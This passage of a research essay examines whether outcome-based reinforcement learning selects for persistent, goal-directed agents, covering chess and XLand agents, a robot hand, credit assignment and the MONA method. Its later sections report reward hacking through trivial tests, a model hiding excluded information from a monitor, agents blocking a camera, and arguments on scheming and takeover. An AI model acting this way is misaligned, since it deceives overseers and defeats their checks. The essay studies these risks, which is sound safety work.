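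The ability extended beyond the training levels, which had a playable area of only 8 by 8 squares. After the researchers replaced the network's final layers, which accepted only one size of level, it solved some much larger levels. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that on a 40-by-40 level, the original network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed.

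### Look-ahead and habit in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone as it chose moves from a single look at the board, without search. The study used 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the move the player would make on its following turn with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity on the square where that later move would land reduced the odds of the correct current move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information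 up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this varied greatly with the position.

These results show that a network can learn to look ahead, but they are weaker evidence about training on outcomes, because Leela's network learned to choose moves by imitating the results of a search program that itself looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that the network uses it everywhere.

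Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network can find a winning move and then not play it. They converted the activity at each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer's choice was the winning move but the final output was a different one. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

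Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. When they altered its activity so that the opponent's threats influenced it less, it solved 72% of these puzzles. The search program that the network imitates would have put 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. Such positions were probably absent from training, where playing safe generally worked well.

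So a network can contain both a general method and special rules, and the rules may determine what it does. Finding a planner inside a model doesn't establish that the planner controls the model's behavior, particularly in unusual situations, where the selection argument's fifth premise predicts re-routing.

### Variety of surfaces, obstacles and goals

The selection argument depends on tasks with varied obstacles, especially ones where the right response depends on the particular situation and its later consequences. Sokoban and chess both have such obstacles, and the two networks trained on them learned to look ahead although each had only a single goal. Changing only the scenery of a game isn't enough, because the agent learns to ignore the scenery and a fixed routine will still work.

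Variety in goals has a different effect. Suppose an agent may receive any of 1,000 goals and meet any of 1,000 obstacles, and the right response depends on both. A separate rule for every pair would take a million rules. An agent that represents the goal separately from its knowledge of obstacles needs only about 2,000 pieces of information and a way to combine them. Training on many goals therefore favors an agent that can work toward whatever goal it is given, the kind of agent the world-model theorem describes. It doesn't favor an agent that pursues a particular outcome without instructions. Leela's network, by contrast, has its target built in and can't be given the goal of losing.

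Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one. But variety in training also helps determine which outcome a system steers toward. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so no number of levels can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. Turner's mazes likewise couldn't teach an agent to prefer the goal to red objects.

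In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, too, varying the questions can't separate a model that aims at correct answers from one that aims at passing the check. The reward differs between them only when the checker makes mistakes, and then it favors the second model.

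## Game and robot agents trained on large families of tasks

Agents that start with random weights and learn only by acting in games or simulators have no human writing to imitate, so any persistence they show must come from their training or from structure that engineers built into them. Researchers can also generate a very large number of tasks for them. For both reasons, they provide the clearest test of premises 4 and 5, that training can find re-routing and that what it strengthens also appears outside the training tasks.

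### Varying the simulator

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can damage the robot, so researchers often train robot policies in a simulator. But a policy may come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Domain randomization addresses this by varying the simulator's details at random instead of trying to get them all right. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues tested the idea on a network that locates objects on a table. They trained it on rendered images with random lighting, camera positions and deliberately unrealistic textures, so that real images might amount to one more variation. On real webcam images, its estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

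That network learned from labeled images, so it had no goal to pursue and no obstacles to get past. The same technique works for policies, but engineers usually begin by calibrating the simulator to the physical system so that the random variations will cover real conditions, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). A policy that works on the real robot may therefore have faced no conditions outside its training range.

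Someone also has to choose the ranges, a step that Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy does there. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the range widens by one step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the range narrows, so the tasks get harder only as fast as the policy can handle them.

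New policies trained on fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than policies trained on gradually widening ranges, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer learning took. The researchers suspect that with enough variation a new policy would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful signal. Gradual widening is one way to supply the early successes that premise 4 depends on.

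### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler task, in which a five-fingered robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand drops the block or runs out of time. The table compares a policy trained on ranges that people chose with two policies trained on automatically widened ranges. The widths are geometric averages over all the parameters, calculated from the researchers' figures.

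| Training ranges | Average width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically | At least 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, much longer training | At least 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges and the one with ranges 1.6 times as wide trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with wider ranges did five times as well on the real hand. Soares's argument implies such a difference between two equally successful models when one has met more varied obstacles. Each policy had only ten trials on the real hand, but the gap is large compared with the uncertainty. A less interesting explanation is that only the wider ranges included the real hand's behavior.

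An existing program worked out the moves to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The simulator varied the cube's size from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, along with friction, motor delays, sensor noise and other properties. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

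The researchers tested the best policy ten times on a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. It completed the sequence twice and at least half of it six times. In these trials, cameras tracked the cube's position and sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence and got halfway in two of ten trials. If every step were equally hard, completing all 43 in 20% of trials would require a success rate of about 96% at each step.

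The hand often recovered from its own mistakes. If it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and then made the correct turn, and if the whole cube slipped, it changed its grip and tried again. It could also make several turns and flips when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, or poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. It had not trained under any of these conditions. The researchers did not count successes and failures in these tests, so we don't know how often the hand was able to keep going.

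The reward makes these recoveries weaker evidence about training on outcomes. The policy received 5 points for each completed turn or flip and lost 20 for dropping the cube, but it also gained or lost reward at every moment as the cube moved closer to or farther from the target position. Turning a wrong face back was therefore rewarded immediately, so the policy never had to learn from a single result at the end that correcting a mistake was worthwhile.

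### Learning about the cube while handling it

The policy had a memory, but its weights didn't change during a trial. Akkaya and colleagues expected that a policy facing more environments than it could memorize would learn to use its memory to work out which one it was in. They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each. In the trials that reached 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. The policy was also most likely to fail during the first few flips.

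They then interfered partway through. Erasing the policy's memory slowed the next flips, even though the cube and the hand had not changed. Changing the physics without warning also slowed the flips, and caused more failures than erasing the memory. Disabling a random joint made failures jump and then gradually decline, though the policy never did as well as policies that had the broken joint from the start.

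A separate small network could also predict some facts about the environment from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, it did no better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but it was soon right more than 80% of the time. It did much worse on the cube's mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces. This fits the theoretical result that an agent must remember a distinction only if forgetting it would make the agent succeed much less often.

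So the training produced more than a fixed set of movements. The policy adjusted to new conditions, and it needed its memory to do so. But what it learned during a trial was how the cube and hand behaved, while its targets came from outside, one at a time.

### Generated games in XLand

XLand is a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind built to vary the goals as well as the conditions. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe three parts of each task. The world consists of terrain, movable objects and starting positions, all generated by a program. The game gives every player a goal, made by combining simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near the opponent" with "and", "or" and "not". The other players are earlier agents, or agents that stand still or move at random. The researchers estimate that more than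 $10^{37}$ different two-player games are possible, without counting the different worlds.

The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward. A game lasts two simulated minutes, and in the main stages of training the reward is 1 at each moment when the goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. An agent gets nothing for coming close, so this reward is much more like outcome-based training than the robot hand's reward is.

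Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. The system therefore tried each task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task only if the random policy did badly and the agent usually beat it without already scoring highly. A population of agents trained in parallel, and the criteria for choosing tasks shifted over time toward ones that produced better agents. There were five generations, and each one after the first started by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

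In the first two generations, the agent also received a reward for satisfying a goal, undoing it, and satisfying it again, which encouraged it to explore. When the researchers removed both this reward and task selection, new agents failed to learn anything meaningful. In a later stage of training, removing task selection reduced performance by about 65%. Reinforcement learning found capable policies in XLand only with a great deal of help in selecting training tasks.

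The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 test tasks it had never seen. The researchers examined the rest and concluded that they were impossible, for example because they required the agent to make an opponent hold an object. Earning some reward is a low standard, since the agent only has to satisfy the goal for a moment. But the test tasks combined new worlds, new games and unfamiliar players, and few could have been solved by luck.

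### Trial and error without a plan

Stooke and colleagues describe two episodes in detail. In one, the agent had to get close to a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp, though every world in training had a way up. The agent walked around the structure and then started throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a flat slab happened to land against the edge of the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

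In the other episode, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow ones near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds they were in an acceptable arrangement, and it stopped moving them.

These episodes look like the robust steering that the selection argument predicts. The agent kept returning to one outcome, even in the first case, where its usual route was missing. But it could have done this without a plan, by moving things around whenever its goal was unsatisfied and stopping when it was satisfied. The researchers say the agent may have thrown objects to search for a hidden ramp, or just out of a habit of moving things around when stuck. Such a habit is a heuristic, but it works against many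 obstacles, including some that were absent from training. It also depends on recognizing success, which the agent had to do without seeing its reward. From the agent's internal activity, the researchers could tell whether the current situation was rewarding with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%.

The researchers chose these episodes as illustrations, so they show what the agent could do but not what it usually did. The agent failed when reaching a target required several ramps.

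### Learning hidden rules in a few attempts

The successor to this agent had to learn about its task by experimenting. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to XLand that could differ from task to task. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent could often see only some of the rules, or none. During training it played each task up to six times in a row, and the world reset between attempts while the agent kept its memory.

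An example shows why this training favors experimenting. Suppose a task has four objects, only one of the six possible pairs produces the object the agent needs, and the agent can test one pair per attempt. An agent that picks a pair at random each time succeeds on 17% of attempts. An agent that never repeats a failed pair and sticks with a successful one succeeds on 17% of first attempts, 33% of second attempts and all sixth attempts, for an average of 58% over the six. With only one attempt per task, the two agents would do equally well, and training would not favor remembering failures. If the same pair worked in every task, the agent could store the answer in its weights instead of experimenting.

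On most of the 1,000 test tasks, the agent improved as it got more attempts. In one task, it first tried different combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, and then repeated the successful combination more and more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

Bauer and colleagues also found that agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. The difference was greater for a larger network. The larger pool contained both more worlds and more games, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. In CoinRun, about 16,000 levels were enough. That game has one goal and no hidden rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast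 suggests that the variety needed grows quickly with the number of things that can differ between tasks.

Training with more attempts per task also mattered. Agents trained with up to six attempts kept improving for up to 13, but no further. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory could keep improving for more than 30 minutes. Agents therefore kept experimenting somewhat longer than they had in training, but how long they persisted depended on how long training had rewarded persistence.

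### A goal given as input or a goal of the agent's own

The hand received a new target after every success, and the XLand agents received a new goal in every game. Stooke and colleagues tested changing the goal in the middle of a game, which never happened in training. In 500 simple tasks, the agent pursued one goal for a while and then received another. It did almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent that had never pursued the first and whose memory had just been erased.

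This is good evidence that training selected for persistence toward whatever goal the agent receives, as with the agent that books train tickets. One would expect this when goals and obstacles both vary, although the engineers also helped by giving the 2021 agent a component designed to relate its goal to what it had seen. The experiment can't show whether the agent would have tried to protect its first goal, because it had no warning of the change and no way to prevent it.

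Some tendencies did persist across goals. The 2021 agent would follow another player to keep track of what that player was doing, whatever its own goal was. It would also "tag" a player who held an object that mattered to its goal, which removed that player from the game for three seconds, whether or not the player intended to get in its way. With more training, the agent became more likely to avoid a conflict by choosing an object that another player didn't want, even when this earned no extra reward on that task.

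These look more like means that help with many goals than like goals in themselves. When the agent satisfied its goal, it often stopped acting. For example, in a task where it had to keep a sphere from rolling down a slope, it trapped the sphere against a wall and stood still for the rest of the game. If it had other goals of its own, it had time to pursue them.

Tagging in XLand illustrates a more worrying part of the selection argument, which is that training can favor removing someone who might interfere, whatever the goal is and even if the goal comes from a person. Being tagged is the closest thing in XLand to being switched off, and in competitive games an agent that avoids it or tags first will usually earn more. Training favored removing other players here because interference was common in the games and the agent had a way to stop it. If the games had penalized tagging a player who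 was only trying to end the game, the reward would have discouraged it.

The results don't distinguish an agent that pursues its stated goal from one that pursues reward, because XLand computes the reward from the goal. The 2023 agent receives its previous reward as an input, so researchers could show it a reward that conflicted with its goal and see which one it followed.

### Where the skill stopped

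The agents handled new combinations of things that varied in training much better than changes to things that had always stayed the same. In XLand's training worlds, an agent could never get permanently trapped. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and couldn't get out. A more careful agent could have built a bridge, but nothing in training had rewarded such care. The 2023 agent failed a task, which human players could do, that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

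The single makeshift ramp is the clearest exception, since every training world had a way up. But throwing objects and walking up slopes were both useful in training, and only their combination was new. At the chasm, the agent had to avoid an irreversible mistake, which it couldn't learn to do by trial and error within a single game.

Stooke and colleagues' agent also failed at a task where it had to lead another player, who followed it around, to a particular floor. After 100 million more training steps, which took about 30 minutes, it could consistently do an easier version. Across a set of hand-designed tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's score from at least 39% of the best possible to at least 77%. Agents trained from random weights for the same time mostly earned no reward. Training on many games had therefore given the agent skills it could adapt quickly, even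 to tasks it failed at first.

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent generalist agent for virtual worlds. What we can learn about selection from such agents depends on what their networks had learned from people before their first reward. The XLand agents and the robot hand had learned nothing from people, but their worlds were far simpler than those of language-model agents.

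## Long episodes, rare rewards and the assignment of credit

The XLand agents' persistence seemed to depend on some length in their training, but researchers use one word, "horizon", for three different lengths:

- The task length is the time or number of steps that the whole job takes.
- The episode length is how much of the job training treats as one attempt.
- The credit span is how long before a reward an action can occur and still get credit for it.

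Suppose a company wants an AI to run a six-month software project. It might train the AI on episodes of one working day and credit each action only with rewards that arrive within the next hour (the credit span). If a careless choice on Monday morning ruins Thursday's work, nothing in the training discourages that choice, because the episode ended on Monday evening. If the choice ruins Monday afternoon's work, the damage falls inside the episode but outside the credit span.

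The selection argument relies on long tasks because they contain varied obstacles. But a long task is not enough by itself, because training directly strengthens re-routing only if the detour and the reward it leads to fall within one credit span.

### What another attempt costs

In the earlier programming example, each attempt passes the tests with probability 0.3, so another attempt after a failure is worth 0.3 in expected reward. If retrying carries a penalty, training favors it only while the penalty is below 0.3.

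Let $c$ be the cost of each attempt after the first. A model that makes up to three attempts needs 1.19 extra attempts on average (0.7 for the second and 0.49 for the third), so its expected reward is $0.3 + 1.19\,(0.3 - c)$. A model that always stops after one attempt earns 0.3 on average. The last column shows the average push toward retrying when the model follows each of these two strategies half the time.

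| Cost of an extra attempt | Reward for retrying | Push toward retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | +0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.538 | +0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.181 | −0.030 |

Here a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will succeed, so the threshold is the same after ten failures as after one. On most real tasks, repeated failure is a sign that the task may be impossible. Suppose that half of the tasks are impossible and an attempt at any of the others succeeds 60% of the time. The first attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but if every earlier attempt has failed, the second succeeds only 17% of the time, the third 8% and the fourth 4%. If success earns a reward of 1 and each extra attempt carries a penalty of 0.1, the best policy tries twice and gives up. Training then favors policies that try again after a failure but stop when another attempt is too unlikely to succeed.

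Developers determine how strongly training discourages retries, sometimes without realizing it. If they subtract 0.01 from the reward for every step, an attempt of 10 steps loses 0.1 and one of 30 steps loses 0.3, so training discourages longer retries more. If they instead limit the episode to 50 steps and each attempt takes 20, the second attempt loses no reward, but the third is worthless because there is no time to finish it.

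*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which describes training on long interactive tasks, trained a model to repair software with a limit of 80 turns. The reward was 1 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for a patch that failed them, and −0.2 if the model crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch. Suppose the model has a patch that it knows is wrong. Submitting it earns 0. Trying again, with a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of running out of time, earns −0.05 on average, so submitting the bad patch is better. Without the penalty, trying again would earn more on average, however small the chance of success.

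### When nearly every attempt fails

Generous limits make persistence pay, but they also make room for tasks that a model seldom completes. The fixed routine in the earlier fifty-step task succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Methods like DeepSeek's learn only from a batch that contains both successes and failures. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance that a batch of $n$ does so is

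$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

At a success rate of 0.5%, a batch of eight attempts contains at least one success about 4% of the time. Each result also provides little information, measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. An expected failure provides almost none, and the average per attempt at a task with success rate $p$ is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits.

| Success rate | Useful batches of 8 | Useful batches of 32 | Bits per result |
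|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 15% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 34% | 81% | 0.29 |

The last row shows that training also slows down on tasks the model has nearly mastered. To get a useful batch 90% of the time, a developer needs about 45 attempts per task at a 5% success rate, and about 460 at 0.5%.

When one attempt in a batch of eight succeeds, DeepSeek's method gives it a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the update depends mostly on that one attempt. It may have succeeded because the model persisted, or because the model happened to guess a file name.

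The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve the credit for a result. The basic update rule gives every action in an episode the same credit, and only averaging over many episodes separates the useful actions from the rest. For example, a model might make 50 random choices between two options in each episode. Forty-nine have no effect, and in the other, picking the better option raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average push toward the better option is 0.05 per episode, but every choice also gets a random push of about 0.25 toward one option or the other. After about 25 episodes, the useful push is as large as the typical random push on a single choice. Matching the random pushes on all 50 choices together takes about 1,250 episodes. With 100 choices, the second figure would be 2,500.

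### Four responses

Discounting multiplies the credit an action gets for a later reward by a factor such as 0.99 for each step in between. At 0.99, credit halves about every 69 steps, and an action 500 steps before the reward gets less than 1% of it. This removes much of the noise, but also most of the incentive to prepare early for something that matters late. Discounting also makes a delayed success worth less, but a submitted failure is worth zero whenever it arrives. So discounting weakens the push toward retrying but never reverses it, whereas a penalty on each step can reverse it.

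With value estimates, actions can get credit sooner. A second network learns to predict the final reward from the current situation, and each action gets credit for how much it changes the prediction. If the chance of success is 30% before a model reads an error log and 60% afterward, reading the log gets a credit of 0.3 immediately, even if the result is hours away. The training is still based on outcomes, because the second network predicts the final reward. But the network has to learn its predictions from results, and when only one attempt in 200 succeeds, it can be right 99.5% of the time by always predicting failure. DeepSeek's method doesn't use a second network, which is simpler but gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

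A curriculum changes the tasks but not the reward. In the fifty-step task, a developer could save the state after step 40 and start episodes there. The fixed routine finishes the remaining ten steps 35% of the time and the re-routing policy 82%, so nearly every batch is useful for training. As the model improves, the developer can move the starting point back toward the beginning. The automatically widening ranges for the robot hand and the selection of XLand tasks served a similar purpose.

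Intermediate rewards give credit for partial success, such as 0.6 for passing six of ten tests. Failed attempts can then get different rewards, so the model can learn from a batch with no full success. But the attempt that passes six tests may have taken an approach that can never pass the other four. Rewards for planned milestones can also discourage re-routing. A model that finds a way to finish a project without building the planned prototype loses the reward for the prototype. Of these four responses, intermediate rewards bring training closest to process-based feedback.

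### Ord's argument about information

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a program marks as a success or failure, the model gets at most one bit after a whole episode. If an episode takes over 10,000 tokens, which he considers typical for reasoning problems, this is less than 0.0001 bits per token.

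Longer tasks make the gap wider. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed around a million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which it completed half the time. Training on those tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens. He concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation.

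These are upper bounds, as Ord acknowledges, so they don't show how much a model learns under either method. He also notes that partial credit could convey more than one bit per episode, though he doubts a model could use more than a few. He adds that knowing whether you succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored attempts can have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, whereas pretraining on ten trillion tokens offers trillions of bits. The model therefore can't have learned a large body of new knowledge from the results alone. But if a model already sometimes stops and sometimes retries, training in principle needs very little information to favor one over the other. The limit on information is therefore a much smaller problem for premise 4, that training can find re-routing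 and strengthen it, if pretraining has supplied the re-routing.

Ord explains the success of recent reinforcement learning by arguing that it greatly improves the skills developers train but does little for other skills. DeepMind's early agents for Atari games were superhuman at some games, yet training on one game usually impeded learning another. If language models follow the same pattern, his argument counts against premise 5, because the persistence that training strengthens would be mostly limited to tasks like those used in training.

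In a follow-up paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each answer. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the research organization Epoch AI replied that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3. It also argued that scaling reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation per answer.

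### Training on results alone for tasks of many steps

Although results are scarce on long tasks, *Explore More, Drift Less* attributes the difficulty to the way people usually train. Other groups had used batches of eight or fewer attempts, found that the hardest tasks did more harm than good, and either dropped those tasks or added intermediate rewards. The 2026 study instead used larger batches and kept the hardest tasks.

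Its main experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns. Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, trained on only 90 tasks. In each of 90 rounds, it attempted every task 32 times, making 259,200 attempts in total. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise. Two measures kept the policy from collapsing into a few habits as it repeated the same tasks. A small penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the original model, and each batch of attempts was used for only one update.

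The table shows the average percentage of new tasks completed. In the AppWorld rows, the higher limit also let the model write about twice as much text. The last row is from a separate experiment with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, on repairing real software.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, limit of 50 turns | 22.8% | 79.5% |
| AppWorld, limit of 100 turns | 32.4% | 83.2% |
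| Software repair, limit of 80 turns | 31.3% | 47.9% |

The researchers also retrained the AppWorld model with one setting changed at a time. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit lowered the score by 1.8 points, a difference too small to be sure of with one run of each version. Dropping the hardest tasks lowered it by 6 points. Using batches of eight lowered it by 16.4 points, but that version also made only a quarter as many attempts in total. The researchers did not test smaller batches with the same total number of attempts, and they call that comparison the most important open check on their central claim.

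Two details of the method matter for persistence. Training updates commonly average over the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts, which gives each token in a long attempt less weight. The researchers weighted every token equally to preserve long attempts in which the model recovers from its own errors, and going back to the usual method lowered the score by 5.4 points. They also had to repair the software that ran the simulated apps, which sometimes failed in ways that looked like the agent's failures. Similar training runs had leveled off at about 47% before the repairs. Wrongly recorded failures train a model to avoid whatever it was doing at the time, which can include persisting.

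The study is good evidence that training on results alone can work for tasks with dozens of turns. Attempts averaged about 13,400 tokens, including the prompt, so the model received at most one bit per 13,400 tokens. Ord considers rates in this range extremely inefficient, yet the model improved by 57 points. The study is weaker evidence about rare successes, because the untrained model already completed more than a fifth of the test tasks and batches with no successes disappeared within about ten rounds. At a success rate of 0.5%, 85% of batches of 32 would still contain no successes and be useless. The study's claim is limited to settings where a program can check success and doesn't cover open-ended research.

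### Rating the work hour by hour

Larger batches don't help with a task that lasts six months, since nobody can run thousands of six-month attempts. With Ryan Greenblatt's hourly ratings, the task still lasts six months, but each reward covers only an hour of work. At 40 hours a week, that gives about 1,040 rewards instead of one for the outcome. Greenblatt expected such ratings to differ considerably from what would best achieve the objective, in ways that make danger less likely.

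DeepMind researchers tested a version of this idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used the name as an abbreviation of "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all later ones, so it favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the current situation, $r$ the reward at each step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. MONA replaces the sum with $r^A(s_i,a_i)$, an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The credit span shrinks to one step, and any foresight the training rewards is the overseer's.

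In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Graders rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its recorded reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, its recorded reward was lower but its code was better. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing counted toward the earlier decision about which tests to write.

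Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 for correctness, but the code passes 50% of the thorough ones and 95% of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward for passing, so thorough tests total 1.5 and trivial tests total 1.95, which pushes the model toward trivial tests. MONA counts only the reward for correctness, which is the same for both, so it doesn't push the model toward either.

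In a second experiment, models decided on simulated applications and could raise their reward by using information that the rules excluded. Ordinary training produced a model that passed this information from one step to the next in a form a monitor didn't catch. The model trained with MONA didn't use the information, and scored about as well as possible without it.

The third experiment used a small grid game in which pushing a box into a hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent could earn a second point by first blocking the camera's view with one of the two boxes. Blocking the camera earned nothing immediately, but it increased the total reward if the extra work took fewer than 100 steps. When Farquhar and colleagues varied the credit span, only agents with long spans blocked the camera.

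These experiments are the most direct evidence that credit span matters separately from task length, because the tasks stayed the same while the span changed. They are also very simple. The two that used language models had only two steps each, and in the programming experiment the researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

MONA's effect depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the hidden use of information returned. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. It removes the reward for multi-step schemes, but a model could still have learned to scheme from pretraining.

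MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have had great difficulty producing AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, since they think monitoring is enough for now. An agent trained this way could still work around many obstacles to a six-month objective, but only by taking detours that looked promising to the overseer in advance.

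### Goals that reach past the episode

A credit span limits what training rewards, but a model may learn to care about something beyond it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether longer episodes make this more likely. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. An episode in this sense is closer to the credit span than to the length of an attempt.

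His main argument against expecting such goals applies equally to a five-minute episode and a month-long one. No update can depend on what happens after the episode ends, so training doesn't directly push a model to care about it. If a model gives up reward during the episode for something later, training penalizes that choice. The exception is a model that behaves well in training as a means to its later goal.

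Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes raise the probability at least somewhat. A model trained over a month gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, so less would have to change for it to pursue a goal with no time limit. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a month is closer than five minutes to "the indefinite future", but says it isn't clear how to justify this. Simplicity doesn't justify it, since "a month" isn't obviously a more complicated limit than "five minutes".

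A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't run enough year-long episodes, so it might reward each day's work by how likely it seems to lead to profit. If this succeeds, the AI will care about results far beyond its episodes, and how far ahead its goal reaches will depend on how far ahead the evaluators looked. Their judgments are also less precise than real results. The evaluators may be unable to tell an AI that seeks profit honestly from one that seeks it whatever the harm to others, because the two look alike after a day.

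This also applies to Greenblatt's hourly ratings and to MONA. Both remove the reward for setting up a trick that succeeds later, but they still reward work that seems to serve a distant objective. The model might learn to satisfy the overseer each hour, or it might adopt the objective. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test which of these happens.

In a June 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that ordinary training could easily make AI systems deceptive by accident. But he expected developers to use reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not a year. The default prediction should therefore be a system that takes opportunities to get a high score by the end of that period. Taking over the world, he said, would make sense only for a system with much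 longer-term goals. He thought deception learned on short tasks could plausibly generalize to such goals, but he did not expect this by default.

Shah's prediction fits the update rule, and the evidence on persistence gives it some support. The XLand agents kept improving for only about twice as many attempts as they had trained with. The AppWorld model also did better with twice as many turns, but the untrained model gained more from the extra turns, so training may not explain the improvement. Both results concern how long a system can work effectively, so they are only weak evidence about its goals.

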